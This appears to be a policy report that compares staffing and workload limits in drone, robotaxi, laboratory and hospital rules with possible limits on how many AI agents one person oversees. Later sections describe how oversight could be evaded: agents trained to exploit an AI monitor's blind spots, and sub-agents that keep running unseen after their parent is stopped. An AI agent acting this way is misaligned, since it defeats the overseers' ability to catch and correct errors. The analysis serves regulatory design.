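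Planting faults is also riskier with agents than in luggage screening. An artificial bomb disappears from the screen when the test ends, but another agent may copy a planted fault into other files, or act on it, before anyone removes it. An agent may also find and repair the fault before the supervisor sees it. Running the test on a separate copy of the work would avoid these problems, as long as the supervisor can't tell the copy from the original.

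## Numerical limits on supervisors in existing law

Several existing rules limit how many machines, patients or samples one person may be responsible for. The oldest come from medicine. Rules for self-driving vehicles are newer, and most require companies to supervise their vehicles adequately without setting a numerical limit.

| Rule | What it counts | Limit per person | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
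| Small drones, United States | Drones in flight | 1 | Waivers for particular operations |
| Driverless taxis, China | Cars per remote safety operator | 3 | Loosened since 2023 |
| Cervical smears, United States | Slides examined in 24 hours | 100 | Higher limits with some imaging machines |
| Hospital nurses, California | Patients at any one time | 2 in intensive care, 5 on general wards | Sudden emergencies |
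| Anaesthesia under Medicare, United States | Operations directed at once | 4 | Lower payment above the limit |

### One drone per pilot

Under section 107.35 of the US aviation rules, a person may not pilot or act as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time. The limit applies to drones in flight, so a company may own as many as it likes. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) treats the limit as a safeguard against pilots losing control of their aircraft. The agency can fine a pilot up to $75,000 for a violation and suspend the pilot's certificate.

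Anyone who wants to fly several drones at once needs a waiver, according to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. The applicant describes the aircraft and the planned flights, and explains how the flights will be kept safe. The FAA's example application, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application*, covers four identical drones. The firm has obtained waivers for crop spraying and for light shows, in which one pilot can fly hundreds of drones because each follows a programmed path over a closed area.

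The waivers let the FAA judge each operation separately, which makes sense because results from drone experiments vary widely. But reviewing each one takes time. Tempest Droneworx, a contractor that wrote a report on drone traffic for the FAA, objects that involving the agency in every group flight makes everyday use impractical.

The limit of one drone per pilot doesn't apply to some of the country's busiest drone fleets, because the FAA certifies delivery companies as air carriers under a different procedure. Each company's own "operations specifications" set out what it may do. In a comment letter on drone deliveries, the California Attorney General (2026) describes pilots who oversee several automatic flights at a time and take control only when necessary.

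### The proposed Part 108

The FAA has proposed new rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. It published them on 7 August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the White House office that reviews regulations received the final text on 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December. The details below come from the proposal and may change.

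Under Part 108, each company would appoint flight coordinators to oversee its drones and intervene if necessary. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The rule would not set one ratio for everybody. Including emergencies could lower the number a lot. If a coordinator can manage 20 drones in good weather but only 4 when a storm forces all of them to land, the company could assign that person at most 4.

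Drone manufacturers would have to state a ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators in their manuals, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. Manufacturers know their own drones well, but they have an incentive to state a high ratio because it makes the drones cheaper to run and easier to sell. They also can't know how skilled a customer's coordinators will be or where they will fly. The FAA would provide a check, since its *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes evaluating proposals to fly multiple drones case by case.

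The proposal would also cap the number of drones a company could fly under the simpler of two kinds of authorisation, at 100 for package delivery, 25 for aerial surveys and 10 for farming. These caps don't limit supervisors' workload, because a company with 100 drones could employ two coordinators or twenty. A separate rule would limit staff to 14 hours of work a day and 50 hours a week.

Under Part 108, companies would record the date, time and duration of each flight, the drone's registration number and the names of the staff assigned to it. An inspector could use these records to calculate how many drones each coordinator had in the air at any minute, which nobody outside the robotaxi companies can do for robotaxis. The fact sheet's list of records doesn't include every intervention, so an inspector might not be able to tell how much attention the drones needed.

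Drone companies object that the FAA's proposed rule is too strict. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that speakers at an industry meeting said some permits would allow only one drone per supervisor, even if the drones fly themselves. Public safety agencies and utilities already run hundreds of drones from central control rooms under waivers. The speakers wanted limits based on a system's safety record and tested abilities.

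Other critics think the coordinators would have too little control. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry groups commented that coordinators would give only high-level commands and could not fly a drone by hand in an emergency. If that is right, assigning each coordinator fewer drones would give them more time to notice a problem but no better way to deal with it.

### China's three cars per operator

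China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines for self-driving transport services in December 2023. They allowed fully driverless taxis in approved areas if a company had at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. Human Progress, quoting the newsletter *The AV Market Strategist*, attributes the ratio to concerns about traffic safety and job losses among millions of taxi drivers. If the ratio was chosen partly to protect jobs, it is poor evidence of how many cars one person can safely supervise.

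The newsletter reports that China has since loosened the requirement. The robotaxi company Pony.ai announced in its results for early 2025 that it had reached 20 cars per remote operator and aimed for 30 by the end of that year. The number of cars per operator had risen from 3 to 20 in about a year and a half. Without data on what operators missed at each ratio, we can't tell whether 3 was too strict or 20 was too many.

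Pony.ai and Waymo may have similar numbers of cars per operator. The newsletter also contrasts Pony.ai's 20 with Waymo's 43, but it describes Pony.ai's ratio as applying to vehicles on the road, and Waymo's figure on that basis is roughly 14 to 23.

### California, Germany and the United Kingdom

None of these three sets a maximum number of driverless vehicles per remote operator. California requires companies that test driverless cars to monitor each car's status continuously and keep a two-way communication link with it. The state's newer rules also give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from the emergency services, but a company can decide how many people it needs to meet that limit. The limit applies only to these calls, so a car could wait much longer for help if nobody calls about it.

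Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The law regulates the supervisor's duties and qualifications but does not specify how many vehicles one person may supervise. A 2022 ordinance required a technical qualification, such as a degree in mechanical engineering, far more than Part 108 would require of a flight coordinator.

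In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licence for companies that run vehicles with nobody on board in charge. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that each applicant submit a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that its operation will be safe. The regulator can then judge a company's staffing along with its vehicles and software. This allows for differences between companies, but outsiders can't check compliance just by counting supervisors and vehicles.

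The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The office argues that standards should depend on how autonomous a vehicle is and be much stricter for one with no safety driver on board. A limit on communication delay would be hard to set because the office found no research on what delay would make remote assistance dangerous, though it cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Each company has in effect chosen its own limit on delay.

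### One hundred slides a day

Laboratory staff examine cervical smear slides under a microscope for early signs of cancer. Most slides are normal, which makes the abnormal ones easier to miss. In 1987, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that overworked examiners at some American laboratories had missed cancers. The following year, Congress passed a law that led to national limits on examiners' workloads.

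Under the regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Roberson (2012), in comments to a federal advisory committee, quotes its warning that this is an "absolute maximum" and that laboratories must not use it as a performance target. For anyone who examines slides for less than eight hours, the limit falls in proportion:

maximum slides = hours spent examining × 100 / 8

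Someone who spends six hours on slides may therefore examine at most 75, an average of 4.8 minutes each. New York is stricter. Proposed revisions to the laboratory standards of the Wadsworth Center (2026), the state's public health laboratory, give a limit of 80 cervical slides in a workday of at least eight hours, or 6 minutes each.

Each examiner also has a personal limit, which may be well below 100. The laboratory's technical supervisor sets this limit based on the examiner's performance and reassesses it at least every six months. The laboratory measures performance by re-examining at least 10% of the slides the examiner judged normal and by comparing the examiner's findings on abnormal slides with the technical supervisor's.

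This comes close to measuring a detection rate, but the numbers can be small. Suppose an examiner passes 90 slides a day as normal, and one in 300 of them is abnormal. After 120 working days, the examiner has passed 10,800 slides, 36 of them by mistake. Re-examining a random 10% would find only three or four of those mistakes. It would find about two for an examiner who made half as many, so chance could easily make the less accurate examiner look better.

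Federal rules also require a yearly test in which each examiner has two hours to judge ten slides and must score at least 90%. Unlike the seeded tests at airports, this one is separate from ordinary work, so examiners know they are being tested. Their scores therefore show how well they can perform, but not how carefully they usually work.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* requires examiners to document how many slides they examined in each 24-hour period and how many hours they spent on them. They must include slides examined for other employers, so nobody can legally examine 100 slides at one laboratory and then 50 at another. Federal inspectors check these records, and in 2024 they cited laboratories that lacked proper procedures to reduce the limit for part-time work or to record slides and hours. A laboratory that breaks the rules can be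 fined or lose its certificate.

The 1988 law introduced several measures, including re-examination and testing, so the effect of the workload limit is hard to isolate. The evidence on workloads above 100 slides is better, because new machines allowed laboratories to exceed that limit.

### When a machine does part of the examination

Roberson objected in 2012 that the limit dated from before automated screening and asked for more flexibility. Regulators had made exceptions by then. In 2003, they approved an imaging machine that picks out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells for a person to look at first. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that examiners using it could handle up to 200 slides a day. A competing machine later received a limit of 170.

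Laboratories were unsure how to count slides that also needed a full examination by hand. In 2010, the federal agency that enforces the limit settled this by assigning weights to slides. A slide counts as half if the person looks only at the areas the machine selected, as one if the person examines the whole slide, and as one and a half if the person does both. The weighted total may not exceed 100.

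If one slide in five needs a full examination after the examiner has looked at the selected areas, the average weight is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7, and the examiner may handle 100/0.7, or about 143 slides. An examiner could reach 200 only if no slide needed a full examination.

Even the weighted limit may be too high. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested examiners working at different speeds with the first of these machines, and found that accuracy fell significantly above 100 slides a day. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day per examiner. The machine reduced the area a person had to search, but regulators seem to have overestimated how much faster people could work without becoming less accurate.

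### California's nurse ratios

California passed a law in 1999 requiring minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in hospitals, and the ratios took effect in 2004. A nurse may have at most two patients in intensive care, four in an emergency department and five on a general medical or surgical ward. The ratios apply at all times, so a general ward with 20 patients needs four nurses, plus someone to cover their breaks. Hospitals must add nurses if patients are sicker than usual.

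Hospitals must record which nurse was assigned to which patients on every shift. Since 2020, the state has been able to fine a hospital $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one. A hospital can avoid the fine if the shortage was unpredictable and the hospital had already tried everyone on its on-call list.

*Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) surveyed over 22,000 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. On medical and surgical wards, nurses in California had about two fewer patients each than nurses in the other two states. It estimated that matching California's ratios would have reduced deaths among surgical patients by 13.9% in New Jersey and 10.6% in Pennsylvania. However, hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways, and a survey taken at one time can't fully adjust for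 this.

Studies that followed hospitals over time found less evidence that the ratios improved patient safety. Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes*, found that staffing improved in California hospitals that had to hire nurses to comply. But pressure sores, and deaths among patients who had developed complications, didn't improve more there than in hospitals that already met the ratios. Mark, Harless and colleagues (2013) found that deaths after complications fell more in some California hospitals than in other states, but infections from medical care rose more in some.

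The strongest evidence in favour comes from Queensland, Australia, which introduced ratios in 27 public hospitals in 2016. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared those hospitals with 28 others in the state. Over two years, patients' odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in hospitals with the new ratios and didn't change significantly in the others. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice as much as the extra nurses cost. The ratios are ward averages, so a hospital can give one nurse two very sick patients and another nurse six who are nearly ready to go home.

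Cost was a central objection when Massachusetts voted on similar ratios in 2018. A state commission estimated that the ratios would cost $676 million to $949 million a year, and about 70% of voters rejected them. Hospitals also argue that fixed ratios prevent them from responding to sudden changes. During the Covid-19 surge in December 2020, California temporarily allowed intensive-care nurses to care for three patients instead of two.

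Nurses watch for trouble, but they also give medicines and wash and move patients. Adding a nurse can help patients even if nobody notices problems any sooner, so these studies are only indirect evidence about limits on supervision.

### Four operations at once

Anaesthesia is a closer comparison, because one doctor may oversee several operations while a nurse anaesthetist stays with each patient. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, pays the doctor for directing up to four operations at a time, and pays less above four. Among other duties, the doctor must take part in the most demanding stages for each patient and check on the patient often. Insurers can use the start and finish times on bills to check for overlapping cases, without relying on an inspector to visit the hospital.

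Burns, Saager and colleagues (2022) studied almost 580,000 operations at 23 American hospitals. After adjusting for differences between patients and operations, they found that 5.06% of patients died or had serious complications when the doctor covered one or two operations at a time, compared with 5.75% when the doctor covered more than three and up to four. All these operations were within Medicare's limit. The study was observational, so other differences between busy and quiet days may explain part of the gap.

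Epstein and Dexter (2012) used a year of records from one hospital to test whether a doctor could be present at every critical stage. If each doctor had covered two operations, at least one critical stage would have gone without a supervising doctor on 35% of days, rising to 99% of days with three operations per doctor. The main cause was that the first operations of the morning all started at about the same time, so the hospital could have reduced these lapses by staggering its start times, without hiring anyone.

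### Comparing a ratio, a workload cap and a performance duty

China's guideline and California's nurse law set fixed ratios. The slide-review rule caps how much one person may review in a day, and California's 30-second limit is a performance duty. A regulator might want to apply one of these to the hospital delivery robots from the earlier examples.

A ratio of ten robots per operator is the easiest kind of limit to inspect, because an inspector only has to count. But it doesn't account for how much help the robots need. If a hospital has ten robots that each need 2 minutes of help once an hour, their operator is busy for a third of the time. If the hospital replaces them with cheaper robots that need the same help every 20 minutes, the operator has no free time, yet the hospital still complies. The limit also stays at ten if the hospital buys better robots that need less help.

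A cap of, say, 100 requests per shift would account for how much help the robots need, since robots that need more help would reach it sooner. The hospital would then have to bring in another operator or stop some of the robots. But it could also stay under the cap by programming the robots to ask for help less often. A laboratory can't reduce its slide count this way, because someone has to examine every slide. A workload cap is therefore effective only if another rule specifies what people must review.

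The regulator could instead require the hospital to answer 95% of requests within two minutes. The hospital could then choose how many operators to employ, and better robots would save it money. But an operator could meet the target by giving quick, careless answers, and the target wouldn't cover robots that go wrong without asking for help. Article 14 of the EU AI Act imposes a broader duty to ensure effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but sets no number.

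A company can also meet a percentage target despite responding late throughout an emergency. The long stops that Waymo's cars made during the San Francisco power cut equal only about 1% of a recent quarter's remote assistance stops in California. Under a rule that allowed 5% of responses in a quarter to be late, Waymo could have responded late to all of those long stops and still complied. A regulator could prevent this by applying the target to each hour, but companies would then need many spare staff for rare events.

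### What makes a limit easy to inspect

The medical limits are easier to enforce partly because inspectors can check afterwards what happened. Laboratories must keep cervical slides for five years, so a second examiner can check the same cells for anything the first one missed. Hospitals record nurse assignments in writing for every shift, although an inspector who arrives a month later can't observe how well a nurse looked after five patients.

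Licences also help enforce ratios, because they determine who counts. A California hospital can't meet its ratio by listing an untrained assistant as a nurse, and the state can check a nurse's licence number. Companies have more freedom over who assists self-driving cars. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one. Part 108 would not require flight coordinators to hold a pilot's certificate, but they would need at least five hours of supervised experience with the model of drone they oversee.

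Finally, a limit needs a unit that stays the same. Patients can be counted the same way from year to year, though hospitals have to adjust for how sick each one is. Slides also worked well as a unit while a person examined the whole slide. Once a machine chose which parts the person looked at, the same number of slides could represent very different amounts of work, and regulators had to introduce half slides.

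## Whether a ratio or an interval could be a verifiable rule for AI agent fleets

A regulator could limit the number of AI agents per operator or the time an agent may run without a human check. Either limit could rule out extreme understaffing, but compliance wouldn't show that operators catch errors, because a company can often change the ratio or interval without changing the oversight.

No law and no official or academic proposal appears to set a fixed number of AI agents per person. The closest suggestions come from software companies. VirtusLab's *Span of control = how many agents you can effectively supervise* recommends that employers set their own limit for each role. Shah's *Human-Agent Ratio* (2026) treats the ratio as a planning figure that an engineering department calculates from the hours it has available for review. The laws and guidance discussed below also don't set a maximum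 time that an agent may run unattended.

### The argument for a limit

Suppose a law allowed at most ten agents per operator. The case for it rests on four claims:

- An inspector can count the agents.
- An inspector can count the operators.
- Someone outside the company can check both numbers.
- Meeting the limit improves oversight.

A limit on unattended running time also depends on outside checks and better oversight. It needs a record of when each agent started and when a person last checked it, instead of the two counts.

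If a rule set a fixed number of agents per supervisor, companies would know in advance how many supervisors they need, and an inspector wouldn't have to understand what the agents do. A company that doubled its fleet would have to double the number of supervisors even if nothing had gone wrong yet, whereas a rule based on accidents would take effect only after some had happened.

### Whether an inspector can count the agents

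Suppose an online shop uses forty agents to handle refund claims, and a person must spend 3 minutes reviewing each agent's work every 30 minutes. The 120 minutes of review in each half hour would fully occupy four operators. To stay within the 70% rule of thumb for utilisation, the shop needs 120/(30 × 0.7) = 5.7 operators, so it employs six, which is about seven agents per operator.

Now suppose each agent starts five sub-agents, which look up orders, examine photographs of damaged goods and report back to it. The operators still review only the forty agents' results, so their work hasn't changed, but the shop now has 240 agents, or 40 per operator. If each sub-agent runs for only 3 minutes in every 30, an average of 20 are active at a time, so counting only the active sub-agents gives a third ratio.

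| Agents counted | Number | Agents per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that report to a person | 40 | 7 |
| All agents, averaged over time | 60 | 10 |
| All agents, if every sub-agent runs at once | 240 | 40 |

Under a limit of ten agents per person, the shop would need four people if the law counted only the agents that report to a person, and 24 if it counted every agent at the busiest moment.

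In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a harder case, in which a home assistant in 2030 makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. They ask whether this is one agent or eighteen. The copies start out identical, but each has its own task and memory. Agents built by other companies join in, and some no longer exist when investigators arrive three months later. Parts of this story are already real. Arbel and colleagues note that the Kimi K2.5 model can direct up to 100 sub-agents. According to Srinivasan (2026), sub-agents often come from different companies, so a business may not know how many agents its supplier's software has started.

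A law can, however, define a unit to count without settling what an agent is. American regulators defined a unit this way when they began counting some slides as half a slide. A law on agents could, for example, count every program that has its own login and can take actions without waiting for another program's approval. The definition would be somewhat arbitrary, but companies and inspectors could apply it the same way.

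Registering agents could help with counting them. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a register that links each agent to a legally responsible person or company. They point out that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is responsible for it. Arbel and colleagues suggest a new kind of company that AI systems would run and people would own. Its actions would have legal effect only if they carried the company's digital certificate. The certificate would identify the owners but not how many agents they have, because one company could contain any number of agents.

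Registers also miss agents that nobody records. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe sub-agents that keep running unseen after someone stops the agent that started them. They recommend that stopping an agent should also stop all its sub-agents, that each agent should expire after a set time, and that the platform should cap how many run at once. A company that does all this can probably give an inspector an accurate count of its agents. The harder problem is that the count may have little to do with how much work the agents create for a person.

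### Whether an inspector can count the operators

The online shop could list six operators while two of them spend most of the day answering customers' emails. A rule would have to count the time each operator spends on review, much as the slide limit does for part-time examiners. If those two spend a quarter of their time on review, the shop has the equivalent of 4.5 full-time operators.

Many people who oversee agents have no job title for it. A programmer who uses a coding agent is both its user and its supervisor. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such a person has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing what could go wrong. If a law counted every user as an operator, a company could meet a limit on agents per operator just by giving more employees access to agents.

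Some operators can do little more than click a button. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems that include a person only to tick a box and are not designed to respect that person's judgement. The process is effectively automatic because the person approves what the computer has already decided.

A stricter definition would exclude most of these people. It could require training in the task, protected time for review and the power to stop an agent. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to pause a whole workflow, remove an agent's access to tools and undo actions that haven't taken full effect. An inspector could test this by choosing an operator from the roster and asking them to stop a particular agent. Anyone who doesn't know how, or needs a manager's permission, wouldn't count.

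### What an auditor could verify

An auditor would need four kinds of records to check a limit.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Which agents ran, when, and which agent or person started them | Whether others ran without an identifier |
| Action log | What each agent did and in what order | Whether the actions were right |
| Approval times | How long each request was on screen and who approved it | Whether that person read it |
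| Rosters and logins | Who was on duty and had the review screen open | Where their attention was |

The action log should be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes leave a trace. One way is to give each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that altering an old entry makes the codes stop matching. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so it would also have to send the latest code to an outsider at regular intervals. Even then, the log wouldn't show actions that the company never recorded.

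The auditor could look for missing actions in records the company doesn't control. If the company's log shows forty agents but its bill from the model's developer suggests far more use than forty agents would account for, the company has to explain the difference. Banks, cloud providers and business partners hold similar records. This check works less well for a company that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, since no developer sends it a bill.

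Approval times show poor oversight more reliably than good oversight. If an operator approved 200 ten-page documents in ten minutes, each approval took 3 seconds and the operator can't have read them. If each had taken ten minutes, the operator might have read them carefully or left the window open while doing something else. A regulator could use very short times to identify companies that need a closer inspection, but if it set a minimum time, people would just wait before clicking.

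A complete log may also be too hard to understand. Reid and colleagues explain that when agents pass work to one another, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues write that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, may be impossible to answer in practice. Manheim and Homewood conclude that auditing logs for past errors works only if the auditor can identify what happened. A second auditor may catch what the first overlooked, but not if neither understands the system well enough to recognise that kind of failure.

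Reid and colleagues suggest measuring this difficulty by giving reviewers a sample of finished jobs and asking them to work out what happened, why, and where a person could have stepped in. The company records how accurate the reviewers are, how long they take and which handovers between agents they miss. If reviewers can't reconstruct a refund afterwards, with plenty of time, they are unlikely to have understood it in 3 minutes.

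Inspectors could therefore verify a ratio reasonably well from outside, provided the company has to keep these records and the law defines an agent and an operator. A limit on how long an agent can run unattended would be about as easy to verify if any click counted as a check, but much harder if the person had to look properly.

### How a company could meet a limit without overseeing better

Suppose the online shop has only two operators for its forty agents. Even if they worked without a break, they would have 90 seconds for each review instead of 3 minutes. The shop could comply with several limits without giving the operators more time for each review.

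**Merging agents.** Under a limit of ten agents per operator, the shop could combine its forty agents into twenty that each handle twice as many refunds. The ratio would fall from 20 to 10, but the operators would still have the same number of refunds to review.

**Naming extra supervisors.** The shop could list two salespeople as operators even though they never open the review screen. On paper, it would then have four operators with ten agents each.

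The forty agents normally produce 80 approval requests an hour. If the law capped each operator at 14 requests an hour, the shop's two operators could handle only 28. The shop could get under that limit by putting three refunds into each request, which would reduce the number to about 27.

**Asking fewer questions.** The shop could also let agents make small refunds without approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which an agent's request for help goes first to a coordinating program, which decides whether to pass it to a person. Changing one setting in that program could halve the number of requests that reach a person overnight.

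A shop could evade a limit of 30 minutes without a human check by restarting the clock. Its operator could click "checked" every half hour without looking, or its software could replace each agent with a fresh copy after 29 minutes.

Most of these changes can also be made for good reasons. A more reliable agent should ask fewer questions. A reviewer who sees ten refunds together might notice that they all went to the same customer, which could be missed if the refunds were reviewed one at a time. *Agent-Native Applications* also warns that reviews get worse when requests are too frequent or people have too little time for each one. If a regulator banned such changes, it would prevent some improvements, but if it allowed them, it would have to judge each case and lose much of the simplicity of a numerical limit.

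The strongest defence of a ratio is that it can rule out staffing levels at which proper review is impossible. If the shop had one operator for its forty agents, that person would have 45 seconds for each 3-minute review, which is too little however skilled or motivated they are. A limit of ten agents per operator would prohibit this arrangement, and evading the limit would take the shop some effort. A company that neglects oversight out of carelessness, rather than to save money, might hire more people instead.

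This defence supports a limit but gives a regulator no basis for choosing 5, 10 or 40. No experiment has measured how the share of errors people catch changes as they supervise more agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) discusses cases in which an agent asked a researcher whether to stop a laboratory procedure, and concludes that they don't establish the right threshold for involving a person, especially when one operator supervises many agents.

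### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act takes a different approach. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it works. The developer has to make it possible for overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
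- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 sets no maximum for the number of systems per person or the interval between checks. Its only numerical requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a street camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. This sets a minimum number of people per decision but doesn't limit how many decisions each person makes in a day.

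These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

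Even then, many agents may fall outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that helps decide who gets into a university could be covered, while one that writes code for an online shop probably wouldn't be. The number of agents a person oversees doesn't affect this classification.

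Article 14 leaves a lot open even for the agents it does cover. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the article's drafters had in mind a fairly self-contained system that presents a result to a person. When one agent delegates to others, nobody may see the intermediate results. The shop's operators, for instance, see the final refund decision but not the five sub-agents' findings. The paper also raises the question of whether lawyers could interpret Article 14 to allow later audits in place of live supervision, or whether the EU would have to amend it.

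Inspectors also lack an agreed test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when a person understands a system's limits well enough. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development in December 2025, when Spain's AI supervisory agency published its non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). The standard could in principle specify a test, or even a number, without any change to the Act.

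### Capacity limits instead of fixed ratios

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, includes a companion report on managing agents. The companion report starts from the view that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends that people decide at defined points, which depend on an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. It also recommends monitoring agents live, reviewing several actions together and using AI to help with supervision, but it doesn't set a ratio of agents to people.

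Under the Singapore Consensus, agents can be given more autonomy as they demonstrate reliability. This would let a company assign more agents to each person as the evidence improved, which a fixed ratio would prevent. But the evidence would have to include more than a lack of interventions, because poorly supervised agents may have few interventions simply because nobody notices their errors, and they could otherwise gain autonomy fastest.

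Reid and colleagues come closer to a numerical rule with "reviewer capacity thresholds". A company limits each person's review load to what they can sustain over a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. It then tracks how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves an hour, how long they spend on each, how often they refer a request to someone else or override the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

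At the online shop, a 3-minute review time and 70% utilisation would limit each operator to 14 reviews an hour. Six operators could handle 84, slightly more than the usual 80. If a faulty product doubled the number of refund claims, the agents would produce 160 requests an hour. The shop would then have to find six more operators, let requests wait or pause nearly half of its agents. A ratio of seven agents per operator would stay the same throughout the surge, so it wouldn't show the overload.

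The weakness is that the company sets its own capacity limit. If the shop decided that a review takes 1 minute, its limit would rise from 14 to 42 an hour. Reid and colleagues don't suggest a number, and their report describes ways to manage risk without recommending any laws. Measuring the share of planted errors that operators catch provides some protection, because an operator who rushes through 42 reviews an hour should miss more of them.

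### The CASE capacity inequality

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, express a similar idea mathematically. They start from the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Under this law, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. For example, a thermostat that can only turn on the heating can't cool a room on a hot day.

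Their condition for adequate oversight is:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

V(human) is the variety of situations the operators can handle unaided, and V(agents) is the variety the agents can produce. G is the gain from tools such as automatic sorting, summaries and AI-assisted supervision. The condition must hold at the busiest time, not just on average, and Telukunta and colleagues would block any deployment that fails it. If the shop's agents could produce 400 kinds of situation and its operators could handle 50, G would have to be at least 8.

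Requiring enough capacity for the worst hour is sensible, as the San Francisco power cut showed. Telukunta and colleagues present the inequality as something an inspector could test, but they don't establish a standard way to count situations, so the count could vary enormously. Refunds of the wrong amount could be one kind of situation or a hundred, depending on whether different reasons for the mistake are counted separately. The gain is just as hard to measure. A tool that shortens every report to one line lets an operator review more reports, but the operator may catch fewer errors if the summaries leave out important details.

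Telukunta and colleagues also make the stronger claim that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically". They support it with a second inequality:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, A is the agents' behaviour, and O is the oversight system's response. H(A|O) is how unpredictable the agents' behaviour remains to someone who knows that response. The right-hand side is therefore how much information the response gives about the agents' behaviour.

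This inequality can't separate good oversight from bad, because it is always true. A response can't carry more information about the agents than it contains in total. If an operator approves everything without looking, the response never varies, so H(O) is zero. The response also carries no information about the agents, so the right-hand side is zero and the inequality still holds. The argument that people run out of time as agents multiply may still be right, but it depends on workload arithmetic rather than this inequality.

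Their point about interactions is more useful for judging a ratio. Forty agents form 780 possible pairs, while eighty form 3,160. If the shop doubled both its agents and its operators, it would still have about seven agents per operator, but the number of possible pairs per operator would rise from 130 to 263. Most pairs may never interact, and agents working on separate refunds probably wouldn't. But if agents share files or pass each other instructions, a fixed ratio could protect less as the fleet grows.

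### Whether AI monitors make ratios obsolete

If another AI system checks the agents' work, a person needs to look only at the cases it flags. Suppose a monitor checks all 80 of the shop's results each hour and flags 8. Reviewing those at 3 minutes each takes 24 minutes, so one operator could cover all forty agents and be busy 40% of the time. On this view, a legal limit of ten agents per operator would force the shop to hire three more people who would have very little to do.

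The detection rate now depends on both the monitor and the operator:

overall detection rate = share of errors the monitor flags × share of flagged errors the operator catches

Suppose 4 of the 80 results contain errors. The monitor flags 3 of them, along with 5 correct results, and the operator catches 80% of the flagged errors. The overall detection rate is 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%. A staffing rule that added operators could raise it to 75% at most, because nobody looks at the error the monitor missed.

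The monitor may miss the same errors that the agents make. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI evaluator can share the weaknesses of the system it evaluates, or be too ready to agree with it. Developers can make this worse by training agents to score well with the monitor, since the agents may learn to exploit its blind spots. The Singapore Consensus also warns that people may struggle to verify an oversight system that itself consists of AI.

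AI monitoring therefore weakens the case for a fixed ratio, but only where someone has measured how well the monitor works. The shop could measure this by having people check a random sample of the results that the monitor didn't flag. If they checked 300 and found no errors, the 3/T calculation would put the error rate among unflagged results below about 1%, provided the checkers themselves missed nothing. With 72 unflagged results an hour, there could still be up to about six errors in an eight-hour day.

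### Whether human oversight can scale at all

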